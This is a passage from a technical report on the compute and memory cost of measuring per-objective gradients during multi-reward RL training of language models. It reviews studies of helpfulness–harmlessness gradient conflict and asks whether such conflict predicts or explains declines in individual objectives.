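Splitting an update takes extra memory and time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per entry, so four objectives need 56 GB. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for Adam's two running averages in a Qwen model of this size, so the four gradients take as much memory as the whole optimiser state. Large runs *shard* such data, storing only a slice on each GPU. Across eight GPUs, the four gradients take 7 GB per GPU. For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, a single gradient would take 1.3 TB in total.

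Splitting the Adam step exactly by objective takes more memory and computation, because each objective needs its own first moment. At four bytes per entry, the four first moments take up 112 GB. Updating them requires each objective's gradient at every step, so occasional measurements aren't enough. A developer who measures only occasionally can split the part of the step that comes from the current gradient and record the part from older gradients as a single row labelled "momentum". With the usual settings, though, the current gradient has only a tenth of the weight in Adam's first moment.

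### Time per step

Separating the gradients requires extra backward passes but no extra sampling, because all the objectives use the same sampled responses. Suppose training takes 30 per cent of a step and sampling and scoring take the rest. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so it takes about two thirds of the training time, or 20 per cent of the step. The ordinary backward pass gives the total gradient. With four objectives, three extra backward passes give the gradients for three of them, and subtracting these from the total gives the fourth. The extra passes add 60 per cent to the time for a measured step, or 3 per cent overall if the developer measures one step in twenty.

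Subtraction is inaccurate for an objective with a very small gradient, because rounding errors in the total can be larger than the gradient itself. The estimate also assumes that the GPU keeps the forward pass's intermediate results for reuse. Long responses often leave too little memory to store them, and repeating the forward pass each time raises the figures to 90 and 4.5 per cent.

The share of time spent on training varies widely. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO on 8-billion-parameter Qwen models in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) compares an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. The last two columns below show the results of the calculation above for both papers' timings.

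| Run | Training share of step | Three extra backward passes | Measuring one step in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues, reasoning model | 17% | +34% | +1.7% |
| Iso and colleagues, base model | 21% | +41% | +2.1% |
| Same base model with faster sampling | 28% | +57% | +2.8% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8B, first stage | 22% | +44% | +2.2% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30B mixture of experts, first stage | 41% | +82% | +4.1% |

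Longer responses take more time to sample, so the extra passes lengthen a step by a smaller proportion. In the second stage of the Cantonese runs, sampling took 81 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger one. Asynchronous training makes the proportion larger, because some GPUs sample new responses while others train. In one such run by Iso and colleagues, training waited only 0.6 seconds of a 60.5-second step for new responses. If the remaining stages kept their earlier proportions, three extra passes would add about 120 per cent to the time of a measured step, or 6 per cent overall.

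### Micro-batches, shards and experts

Training software usually splits a large batch into *micro-batches* small enough to fit in memory and sums the gradients from every backward pass in one buffer per parameter. To get four sums instead of one, a developer can keep four buffers per parameter and run several backward passes on each micro-batch. Alternatively, they can process all the micro-batches once per objective and move each finished gradient to ordinary computer memory. This saves GPU memory but repeats every forward pass.

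Inner products between gradients must be computed after the last micro-batch. The product of two sums includes terms that pair one micro-batch with another. Averaging the micro-batches' separate inner products omits these terms, so the average would give too much weight to the noise from shared responses.

Developers can make the same mistake across GPUs. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that captures gradients with *hooks*, functions that run automatically during a pass. In data-parallel training, where each GPU holds a full copy of the model, hooks on the parameters run before the GPUs combine their gradients, so they capture only the gradient of each GPU's own responses. When the parameters are sharded, those hooks don't run, and the library has to detect the end of the backward pass in another way. Once each GPU holds its slice of the combined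 gradients, it computes the inner products of matching slices, and the GPUs add up the results. For two rewards, Fang and colleagues need only three of these sums, the two squared norms and the inner product of the two gradients.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert's gradient comes only from the tokens it processed. An expert that received few tokens has a noisy gradient, and one that received none has a gradient of zero, which can't be used to tell whether the objectives agree. The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, even though each token uses only a fraction of them. For the 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model, one gradient takes 60 GB.

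### Measuring fewer parameters

The simplest way to reduce memory and compute is to measure only the last layer's gradients, as Li and colleagues do for Mistral-7B. Each of the model's 32 layers has about 218 million parameters, so four gradients take 1.7 GB instead of 56 GB, and the backward pass can stop after the last layer. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses only the output projection, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible token. It compares gradients of single correct responses during GRPO, using a small fraction of the compute of a full pass.

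However, the gradient of the output projection shows only part of the conflict between objectives. For each token, this gradient is the product of the final activations and the error in the predicted probabilities, so two responses produce similar gradients if they use the same words in similar contexts. If two objectives train the model to recognise dangerous requests in incompatible ways, the conflict may lie mostly in earlier layers.

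Lu and colleagues instead use only layers 10 to 25 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, because they say middle layers encode the most abstract and general patterns. Storing gradients for these 16 layers takes 44 per cent of the memory needed for all 36. The backward pass still takes nearly 60 per cent of its usual time, because it must go through the top ten layers first. Runs with this method averaged 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 hours for their other method, which needs no per-objective gradients. The runs also differed in clipping and learning-rate schedule, so the ten-hour difference doesn't measure how much time the separate gradients add.

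*Low-rank adapters* offer another saving. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and adapters of rank 32, the two thin matrices have 1.6 per cent as many entries as $W$. If the run trains only adapters, their gradients are the complete gradients and the developer loses nothing. If the run trains all the weights, the developer can attach adapters just for the measurement. $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so with $G$ for the full gradient of $W$,

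$$\nabla_B = G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A = B^\top G = 0.$$

A new adapter therefore records a random projection of the full gradient.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) combine these savings for gradients of single responses in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They choose the five layers where the activations change most from one layer to the next, attach rank-32 adapters to the attention matrices, and project the resulting gradients to 1,024 numbers. In their timing test, this took 2.82 minutes, compared with 10.20 for adapters on every layer and 120 for full gradients. Using fewer layers also made their detector more accurate, but this doesn't show that the same layers would reveal conflicts between objectives.

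### Gradient sketches and their error

A *gradient sketch* is a short vector $z = Rg$, where $R$ is a random matrix with $m$ rows. With suitably scaled entries, the inner product of two sketches equals the inner product of the original gradients on average. For a dense random matrix, the error in a cosine is about

$$\frac{1-\cos^2}{\sqrt m},$$

regardless of how many parameters the model has. At 8,192 dimensions, this standard error is 0.011 for a cosine near zero and 0.008 for a cosine of −0.5. The sketch takes 32 KB. With the 1,024 dimensions that Wang and colleagues use, the error near zero is 0.031.

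An 8,192-dimensional sketch therefore can't distinguish a cosine within about 0.02 of zero from zero. It can miss conflicts that matter, such as the earlier case in which a cosine of −0.01 was enough to make the weaker objective fall. Sampling noise can also shrink the measured cosine of a real conflict into this range. With reliabilities of 0.1, a true cosine of −0.1 is measured as −0.01. Reducing the sketch error to 0.001 would take a million dimensions.

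Averaging over repeated measurements also reduces the error, but only if the developer draws a new $R$ each time, because much of the error can persist from step to step with a fixed matrix. Twenty measurements with new matrices reduce an error of 0.011 to about 0.0025. But two sketches are comparable only if they use the same $R$, so a developer who wants to compare today's gradient with a saved probe gradient needs to keep the old matrix or the random seed that generated it.

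Sketches that reconstruct gradients poorly can still be good for comparing them. Zhang and colleagues train models directly from sketches of each weight matrix's gradient. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the reconstructed and full gradients was only 0.046 at rank 4 and 0.348 at rank 256. These values are almost exactly what random projection should give, which is about $\sqrt{r/(k+r)}$ at rank $r$ for a matrix with $k$ columns. The low cosines reflect how much of the gradient the projection discards, not the error in an inner product estimated from sketches.

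The matrix $R$ is itself a problem. For 7 billion parameters and 8,192 dimensions, it would have 57 trillion entries. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses a separate, smaller random matrix for each part of the model and joins the results. A cheaper method uses the structure of a linear layer, whose gradient is a sum over tokens of $\delta_t h_t^\top$, where $h_t$ is the layer's input and $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. Projecting the two vectors separately gives

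$$\sum_t (P\delta_t)(Qh_t)^\top,$$

which requires only the two small matrices $P$ and $Q$. *LoRIF* (2026) uses this two-sided projection and then compresses the result further for storage.

The two-sided projection can be less accurate than its size suggests. If $P$ and $Q$ each have 64 rows, the sketch of one weight matrix has 4,096 numbers, and a dense projection of that size would have an error of 0.016. But if two gradients have the same inputs and perpendicular derivatives, only the 64 rows of $P$ separate them, and the error is about 0.125. Across 200 weight matrices that contribute equally, this error would average out to about 0.009, but a conflict in a single layer would still be hard to see.

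### One sketch per response

When several rewards score the same responses, the developer doesn't need a backward pass for each reward. Every per-objective gradient is a weighted sum of the same response gradients, and sketching preserves sums exactly. The procedure is as follows:

1. Save the batch of responses with every reward's scores, and fix the random seed for the projection.
2. Run one forward and backward pass in which every response has a weight of 1, and sketch each response gradient $s_i$ as $z_i = R s_i$.
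3. For objective $k$, calculate each response's weight $a_{k,i}$ from the logged scores, using the centring, reward weights and shared divisor of the actual run.
4. Add up the weighted sketches, $\hat g_k = \frac1N \sum_i a_{k,i}\, z_i$.
5. Calculate norms, inner products and cosines from the sums.

The sketches for 512 responses take 17 MB, whereas the full gradients would take 7.2 TB. Adding an objective requires only its scores, even if the developer thinks of it after the run. Splitting the batch into halves or shuffling a reward 1,000 times for a baseline takes almost no extra time, while with full gradients every shuffle would need its own backward pass. In the example, the pass in step 2 adds 30 per cent to a measured step, plus the time for sketching, regardless of the number of objectives.

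Response gradients captured during ordinary training can't reliably replace that pass, because GRPO has already multiplied each of them by the response's total advantage. In the earlier four-response example, the dangerous answer and the refusal both had a total advantage of zero, so ordinary training would record nothing for the two responses on which helpfulness and harmlessness disagree most.

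The per-objective weights must also match the loss. Some versions of GRPO, such as the one given in *DaGRPO* (2025), divide each response's contribution by its length, so the weights need the same division. After the first update on a batch, the response gradient should include the probability ratios and the shared clipping mask. Objectives that apply to different parts of a response need one sketch per part, and an entropy bonus needs its own backward pass.

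Shares of the Adam step are harder to sketch because the developer has to divide each entry by the square root of Adam's second moment before the projection mixes the entries together. Liu and colleagues avoid the mixing by keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries instead of projecting them all. But their built-in Adam option updates the second moment separately for each example, so the results don't sum to the actual step. A developer would have to replace these separate second moments with the one from the run.

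### Software and model size

Standard training never forms a separate gradient for each response, because the software sums over the batch as it goes. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) notes that computing full gradients before projecting them keeps most of the overhead, and sketches them during the backward pass instead. The dattri-LLM library can do this too. Its hooks record the $h_t$ and $\delta_t$ vectors in existing training loops, including a widely used GRPO trainer, without changing their code. For each layer, it then estimates whether using these vectors or the full matrix takes less arithmetic. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the vectors take less memory only up to 2,048 tokens. The long responses in the Cantonese mixture-of-experts run averaged about 3,700 tokens.

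*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that sketching adapter gradients during supervised fine-tuning added 2.6 per cent to training time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3 per cent for a 6.9-billion-parameter one, including the time to collect curvature statistics. The two runs used different number formats, so the difference may not be due to size alone. Both figures may be too low for reinforcement learning, since the 1-billion-parameter test used texts of only 128 tokens. Projection can also become a bottleneck when every example needs a sketch, so *FlashSketch* (2026) develops faster GPU code for it.

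TorchJD, a PyTorch library, suits objectives that have separate losses. The paper behind it, *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), shows how to compute all the inner products between gradients layer by layer, without holding all the gradients in memory at once. Four objectives require ten inner products, including each gradient's product with itself. This method saves memory only if the whole measurement batch fits into one pass, because with micro-batches each layer's gradients are incomplete until the last one. The inner products also can't be used later to compare the gradients with a new probe gradient.

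The size of the largest model studied varies with the kind of gradient computed. Fang and colleagues computed full per-objective gradients at every minibatch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 100 steps of their mathematics run took about 22 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Lu and colleagues used gradients from selected layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model for over 1,100 steps on one eight-GPU machine, but they sketched only the total gradient. Liu and colleagues handled 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs, processing 6.9 texts of 512 tokens per second, a rate at which a batch of 512 texts would take 74 seconds. They computed gradients of single texts under an ordinary prediction loss, which shows that the computation is feasible at that size but not that per-objective gradients from reinforcement learning would be informative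 there.

### Measuring at intervals

Measuring one step in twenty cuts the extra computation for any of these methods by 95 per cent, but noise limits how useful the measurements are. The running average described earlier is equivalent to averaging about 19 measurements, which would take 380 steps to collect at this rate. DeepSeek used its preference rewards for only 400 steps, so the average would be ready only near the end of that stage. Measuring 20 consecutive steps out of every 400 takes the same amount of computation and shows more precisely when a conflict occurred, but the developer learns nothing about the 380 steps in between.

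Sampling new responses can take longer than computing the gradients, and sampling a separate batch to test an update takes up most of the time of a training step. The next training batch can be used instead, because the software has to sample it anyway. Its gradients are computed on the model just after the update instead of just before it, which makes little difference if the step was small.

The table compares the options for a 7-billion-parameter model with four objectives, two bytes per gradient entry and training at 30 per cent of step time. It assumes the GPU keeps the forward pass's results when an option needs several backward passes. It excludes projection time.

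| Option | Gradient memory | Added to a measured step | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 56 GB | 60% | Conflict in any layer; comparison with probes and parameter changes |
| Inner products layer by layer | About 2 GB, if the batch fits in one pass | About 60% | Norms and cosines, for each layer if saved; no later comparisons |
| Selected middle layers | About 25 GB | About 35% | Conflict in those layers only |
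| Last layer | 1.7 GB | About 2% | Conflict close to the output |
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | About 0.7 GB | About 30% | Everything if the run trains only adapters; otherwise a random projection |
| One 8,192-number sketch per response | 17 MB for 512 responses | 30% | Any reward on those responses; cosines more than about 0.02 from zero; no separate layers |
| Any of these, one step in twenty | Unchanged | One twentieth on average | Changes that last long enough to average out the noise |

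## What conflict measurements have found in language models

Studies of conflict in language models often report the cosine between two gradients. Some compare gradients from two datasets or tasks, each with its own prompts. Few compare gradients from two rewards on the same responses, which is what a developer measures when splitting an update by objective.

### Conflict between datasets

The clearest case of conflict occurs when companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, where a few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) compared the gradient of the customer's data with the gradient of a separate set of safety examples. The cosine between them was 0.02 when none of the customer's examples were harmful. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all were. Both gradients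 come from supervised losses on different prompts, so this measurement compares datasets.

Simple mixing accounts for most of this trend. The gradient of a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients of its parts, and the midpoint between the two end values is −0.07, close to the measured −0.09. The harmful examples teach the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety examples teach it to refuse, so the result is most useful as a check on the method. It shows that the cosine turns negative when two datasets clearly teach opposite behaviour.

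The cosine can be close to zero even when the harm is large. One defence that Yi and colleagues tested mixes safety examples into the customer's data. With 5 per cent harmful examples, the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of harmful test prompts. With 25 per cent, the cosine was only −0.05, but the model gave unsafe answers to 37.5 per cent of the prompts.

Cai and colleagues used their conflict score for attention heads, mentioned earlier, to find the parts of a model where safety and general ability conflict. They computed it from 500 harmful prompts and 500 general-knowledge questions, so it again compares datasets. They then trained three models for safety, changing only a quarter of the heads each time. The table gives average scores for general ability and then for safety.

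| Model | Before training | Random heads | Highest-conflict heads | Lowest-conflict heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 66.1 / 67.2 | 57.8 / 94.4 | 56.0 / 91.8 | 61.3 / 92.6 |
| Qwen, 7B | 76.9 / 57.3 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 73.3 / 81.5 |
| Mistral, 7B | 35.5 / 50.1 | 30.9 / 66.1 | 19.3 / 70.2 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In all three models, training the lowest-conflict heads preserved more general ability than training the highest-conflict ones. The difference was largest for Qwen, at over 18 points. For Mistral, training the lowest-conflict heads also resulted in a safety score five points lower than training the highest-conflict ones.

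It is less clear whether gradient conflict explains these differences. Each head's score is the product of a gradient term and a sensitivity term, which is measured by switching off the head. If the cosines for single heads lie between −0.16 and 0.16, the gradient term varies only from 0.42 to 0.58, while the sensitivity term can vary more than sevenfold. The ranking would then mostly reflect how much the benchmarks depend on each head, which a developer can measure without gradients. Ranking the heads by the gradient term alone would test this.

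### Separate tasks in reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, coding or logic, then measured the cosine between the total parameter changes for different tasks. The cosine averaged about 0.00001 for reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, its absolute value ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and some changes pointed in opposite directions.

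Supervised training on a sequence of tasks lowered average accuracy by 23.1 per cent relative to the starting model, while reinforcement learning on the same sequence raised it by 24.9 per cent. Adding together the parameter changes from separate single-task runs preserved about 95 per cent of the single-task models' performance for reinforcement learning, compared with 66 per cent for supervised training.

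Their explanation rests on the cancellation mentioned earlier. If $\bar s$ is the average of the response gradients $s_i$ for a prompt, then

$$\sum_i A_i\, s_i = \sum_i A_i\,(s_i - \bar s), \qquad \text{because } \sum_i A_i = 0.$$

The gradients of all the responses share a direction. Negative advantages can cancel it in reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning has none, so two tasks can both push the model strongly along it. In the reinforcement learning runs, response gradients had a length of about 0.1, which fell to about 0.01 after the average gradient was subtracted.

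Zhu and colleagues then prove that the size of these remainders puts an upper limit on the inner product between two tasks' gradients. But this doesn't limit the cosine, which doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths. To explain the right angles, they also have to assume that the remainders from different tasks are independent, on the grounds that the prompts and responses are separate samples.

That assumption fails when several rewards score the same responses. The shared direction still cancels, but the objectives weight the same remainders. In the earlier four-response example, the centred scores for helpfulness and harmlessness each sum to zero, yet the cosine between the two objectives' gradients is −0.86 if the response gradients are perpendicular and equally long. Two identical rewards would have a cosine of 1. The near-zero cosines between tasks are therefore no reason to expect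 near-zero cosines between rewards.

Training on one task can affect performance on another even when their updates are perpendicular. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9 to 42.5 per cent, more than half the gain from training on science. The cosine between two parameter changes shows whether both runs moved the model in the same direction, but whether the mathematics update helps with science depends on its inner product with the gradient of science performance.

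### Several rewards on the same responses

Fang and colleagues came closest to the comparison a developer would want. They trained a Qwen model using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both of which scored every response. In all four versions of their method, the average cosine between the two rewards' gradients at each step was positive through most of training. Conflicts appeared only late in training in two versions and did not appear in the other two.

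This agreement may not hold in other runs. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and few of them are likely to force a choice between helping and refusing. If safe answers to ordinary questions also tend to score as helpful, noise from the shared responses could also have made the cosine positive.

The two versions with late conflicts also earned the highest rewards, which makes sense. When no small step can improve both objectives, their gradients must point in exactly opposite directions unless one is zero, so training that gets close to such a point should produce more conflict. If the cosine turns negative late in a run, the run may be working properly and have used up the easy joint gains.

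*CORD* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using a reward and an auxiliary distillation loss, which trains the model to imitate another model's outputs. The two gradients conflicted, meaning that their cosine was negative, in 1,322 of 2,741 minibatches, or 48.2 per cent. Independent noise alone would produce a rate of about half. If the minibatches were independent, the standard error would be about one percentage point, so the observed rate is hard to distinguish from noise.

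### Conflict before policy training

Some of the tension between objectives arises in the reward model, before anyone trains the policy. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one. On one adversarial test of instruction following, the mixed models preferred the correct response 22 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the helpfulness models and 65 per cent for the harmlessness models.

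Tanwar and Atanasova identified the most active 10% of neurons on helpfulness data and on harmlessness data. Nearly half of the neurons in one group were also in the other, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Copying the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model moved its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether the activations came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. Some of the overlap may come from neurons that are active on almost any text, but the copying experiment shows that the shared neurons affect the scores.

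This limits what splitting the policy's update can reveal. If a company trains one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, the compromise between them happens inside that model. The policy receives a single score, so its gradient can't be separated into helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Using a separate reward model for each objective, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, avoids this form of the problem.

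*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, can look for conflict at this stage. For each reward term, it takes pairs of responses that differ on that term and averages the difference in the reward model's final-layer activations. It classifies two terms as aligned if the cosine between their average differences is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. These thresholds shouldn't be applied to policy gradients, because they would classify even the gradients of a wholly harmful dataset and a safety dataset, which have a cosine of −0.16, as orthogonal.

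Conflict can also come from the preference data. Chen and colleagues used 92,858 pairs of summaries to train models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60 per cent of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so the two objectives favoured different summaries. Lu and Jiang created a similar conflict by including one reward that favours longer answers and another that favours shorter ones.

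Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, tried to remove the conflict at this stage. They used reward models to construct preference pairs on which the objectives are consistent, and proved that a pair reduces conflict only if it meets this criterion. Training on these pairs instead of the original data improved helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 23 per cent. Developers can check data this way before training starts, using reward scores instead of policy gradients.

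### Whether measured conflict predicts harm

A good test of gradients as a monitor would record them without using them to change training, then compare them with what happened to each objective. No published study appears to have done this for several rewards during reinforcement learning. The closest is *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026), which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

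They trained adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one objective and then on a second. During the second stage, they compared the two objectives' gradients on a fixed batch five to eight times per run. They also measured how well the model retained the first objective. The *margin* in the table is how much more strongly the model favours preferred over rejected responses than it did before any training. Accuracy is the share of pairs where that preference grew stronger.

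| Dataset | First objective, then second | Mean cosine | Change in first objective's margin | Change in its accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | −0.007 | −69% | −10.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | −0.004 | −24% | −5.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | −0.003 | +20% | +0.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | −0.002 | −22% | −9.0 |
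| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | −0.001 | +146% | +1.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 0.000 | −7% | −6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | +0.004 | +84% | +2.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | +0.028 | +98% | −9.9 |

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of the losses. They suggest indirect causes, such as the model no longer seeing the first objective's data. If they are right, the cosine would be a poor monitor, since it was close to zero both when a margin fell by two thirds and when a margin more than doubled.

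However, a small cosine can matter more in this setting than in joint training. The second stage has no gradient from the first objective to offset harmful updates, so any persistently negative inner product lowers that objective, and the effect could accumulate over the roughly 281 steps of each HH-RLHF stage. The tiny cosines also contain some information about the outcomes, since their rank correlation with the percentage change in margin is 0.76 across the eight runs. Their rank correlation with the change in accuracy is only 0.24, mainly because the margin doubled in the last row while accuracy fell by ten points. Eight runs with so few measurements and no estimate of gradient noise can't show whether such small values are a useful warning.

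A second diagnostic in the study is weaker. It measures the angle between the adapters' values after the first stage and the direction they moved during the second. The angles were almost exactly 90°. But half of each adapter starts at random values. With the usual initialisation, 224 adapters of rank 32 have a combined length of about $\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} = 48.9$ before any training, and the lengths after the first stage were between 48.8 and 49.4. The values were therefore still mostly the initial random numbers, so the angles would have been close to 90° whatever the adapters had learned in the first stage.

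Cai and colleagues make the strongest claim of prediction, reporting correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between a group of heads' conflict score and the general ability lost for each point of safety gained. Their main experiments divide each model into only four groups, and if the correlations were calculated across those groups, even 0.95 is only just statistically significant. The score also includes the sensitivity term, so the correlations don't show how well gradients alone would predict harm.

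### Whether removing conflict helps

Many methods use per-objective gradients to change the update. If removing conflict reliably improved results, that would be indirect evidence that the measured conflict matters. Multi-task learning research that predates recent language model training gives reason for doubt. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared simply adding up the losses with complex multi-task optimisers, most of which need a gradient for each task. With standard regularisation and stabilisation, the plain sum matched or beat the optimisers in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues suggest that many of these optimisers work partly as regularisers, which would explain how they could help even if conflict wasn't the problem. Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion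 about tuned weighted sums the same year.

The main theoretical reply is that maximizing a weighted sum of objectives can't reach every good compromise, which Lu and colleagues use to justify changing the weights during training. Suppose three possible models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. Neither of the first two beats the third on both objectives, but no choice of weights makes the third the best. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted score is always 0.4, while one of the others scores at least 0.5. How strong this argument is depends on what the model can learn. A policy that behaved like the first model half the time and like the second the other half would average 0.5 on both objectives and beat the third.

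Experiments on language models show some gains, but many of them come from something other than removing conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model on a single reward, one score improved and the other fell badly. They also trained the same model on helpfulness and harmlessness together. With MGDA, it scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness. A rival method that adjusts the two reward weights during training did about as well, with 6.93 and 6.08, and beat MGDA on both scores on a second test set.

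Normalising the gradients first, as the paper's own method GAPO does, raised the scores to 7.48 and 7.92. The shortest weighted average of two gradients of length 1 is always their midpoint, whatever the angle between them. With two objectives, this version of GAPO therefore gives both normalised gradients equal weight, and its improvement over MGDA comes from balancing the gradients' lengths. In another version, the developer chooses the weights for the normalised gradients. This version mostly beat an ordinary weighted sum of rewards at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

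Fang and colleagues separated the two effects directly. Their method partly evens out the lengths of gradients that agree and removes the opposing parts of gradients that conflict. The table gives average scores on three test sets.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| Balancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Conflict removal only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |

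Balancing accounts for nearly all of the gain. No conflicts arose in the version with only conflict removal, so it applied the same updates as the plain sum, and the small difference between their results reflects variation between runs. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which shifts the update towards the objective that would otherwise improve least, scored 5.18 and 6.63, no better than the plain sum. Removing conflict had a larger effect in training a model to solve mathematics problems with short answers, adding 1.2 percentage points to accuracy.

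Lu and colleagues use gradients to set reward weights instead of removing conflict. At each step, they multiply each objective's weight by a factor that grows with the inner product between its gradient and the sum of all the gradients. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with GRPO solved 83.6 per cent of mathematics problems in an average of 650 tokens, with a clarity score of 0.98. The best of three fixed weightings had the same accuracy but used 831 tokens and scored 0.95 for clarity.

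The choice of training settings mattered about as much. In the paper's other experiment, which used a constant learning rate, one of the same fixed weightings reached 83.7 per cent accuracy with 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97, almost the same result without any per-objective gradients. Kurin and colleagues warned about this kind of effect. The method also gave limited gains on two other models, where the objectives were hardest to reconcile because shorter answers meant lower accuracy.

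The weighting rule could make a conflict worse. In the earlier example with helpfulness gradient (3, 0) and harmlessness gradient (−1, 1), the inner products with their sum are 6 and −1. The rule would therefore shift weight from harmlessness to helpfulness, although the update is already lowering the harmlessness objective.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for handling conflict explicitly. Their method, RACO, applies CAGrad to DPO-style losses and caps the correction to keep it consistent with the developer's chosen weights. Without the cap, CAGrad tended to favour the less important objective too much. On the summaries, with weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, a weighted sum mostly improved quality and made brevity worse, while RACO improved both.

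A judge model compared the safety of answers from models trained with RACO and with a weighted sum, for four models and three sets of weights. RACO won more than half the comparisons in 10 of the 12 cases, with an average win rate of 57 per cent. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts. That size would give each percentage a standard error of about 5.5 points, so only three of the 12 results clearly differ from a tie. RACO has an extra setting, the maximum size of the correction, which Chen and colleagues tuned for each model family.

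The largest effect comes from protecting a model against harmful customer data. SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient. As the harmful share of the data rose from 5 to 25 per cent, the rate of unsafe answers stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 per cent. Accuracy on the customer's task averaged 93.7 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. However, Yi and colleagues also changed the safety loss, training the model to match the original model's full next-token distribution instead of just copying refusals. The comparison with other defences therefore doesn't show how much of the protection came from removing conflict.

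This setting also differs from balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. The company doesn't want the model to learn what the harmful examples teach, so it loses little by discarding the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety. When a developer wants both objectives, the opposing part of a gradient may contain something the model should learn, such as answering a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

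## Whether separate gradients say more than reward curves

Separate gradients are worth the extra computation only if they show declines that the curve for each reward misses, show declines sooner than the curves do, or help explain them. The most useful evidence comes from Lu and Jiang, who plotted gradient cosines during training and compared test scores with the covariance between rewards, a statistic that takes less computation. Their results suggest how well the cosines would have worked as a warning signal, though they didn't test this.

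### Falling accuracy without gradient conflict

The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with seven existing methods for combining rewards. The October 2026 version covers nine existing methods, nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and six datasets. Some of the methods, such as a fixed weighted sum, use only the rewards, while others, such as MGDA, use a gradient for each objective.

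Each mathematics response could earn three yes-or-no rewards. The accuracy reward required the right final answer in a box. The clarity reward required a boxed answer and visible steps, such as two numbered items or words like "first" and "then". The conciseness reward went to any response shorter than the average of all training responses so far. That average falls as responses shorten, so the reward keeps pushing the model to write less.

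Lu and Jiang count it as interference when one objective falls from its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15 per cent of its range while another objective improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, which covered the nine methods and one of their own on three models. Accuracy fell in all 19, and 18 of them used one of two closely related Qwen2.5 models.

For one of those models, trained with equal weights, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while responses shrank from 989 to 113 tokens. A developer who watched only the average of the three test scores would have missed the fall in accuracy, because the average rose from 0.35 to 0.77. When Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone, accuracy ended 0.06 below its peak, compared with 0.14 in the joint run, so the other rewards probably caused most of the fall. Some drop would appear even if accuracy held steady,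 because the peak is the best of about 60 noisy evaluations on 100 test problems.

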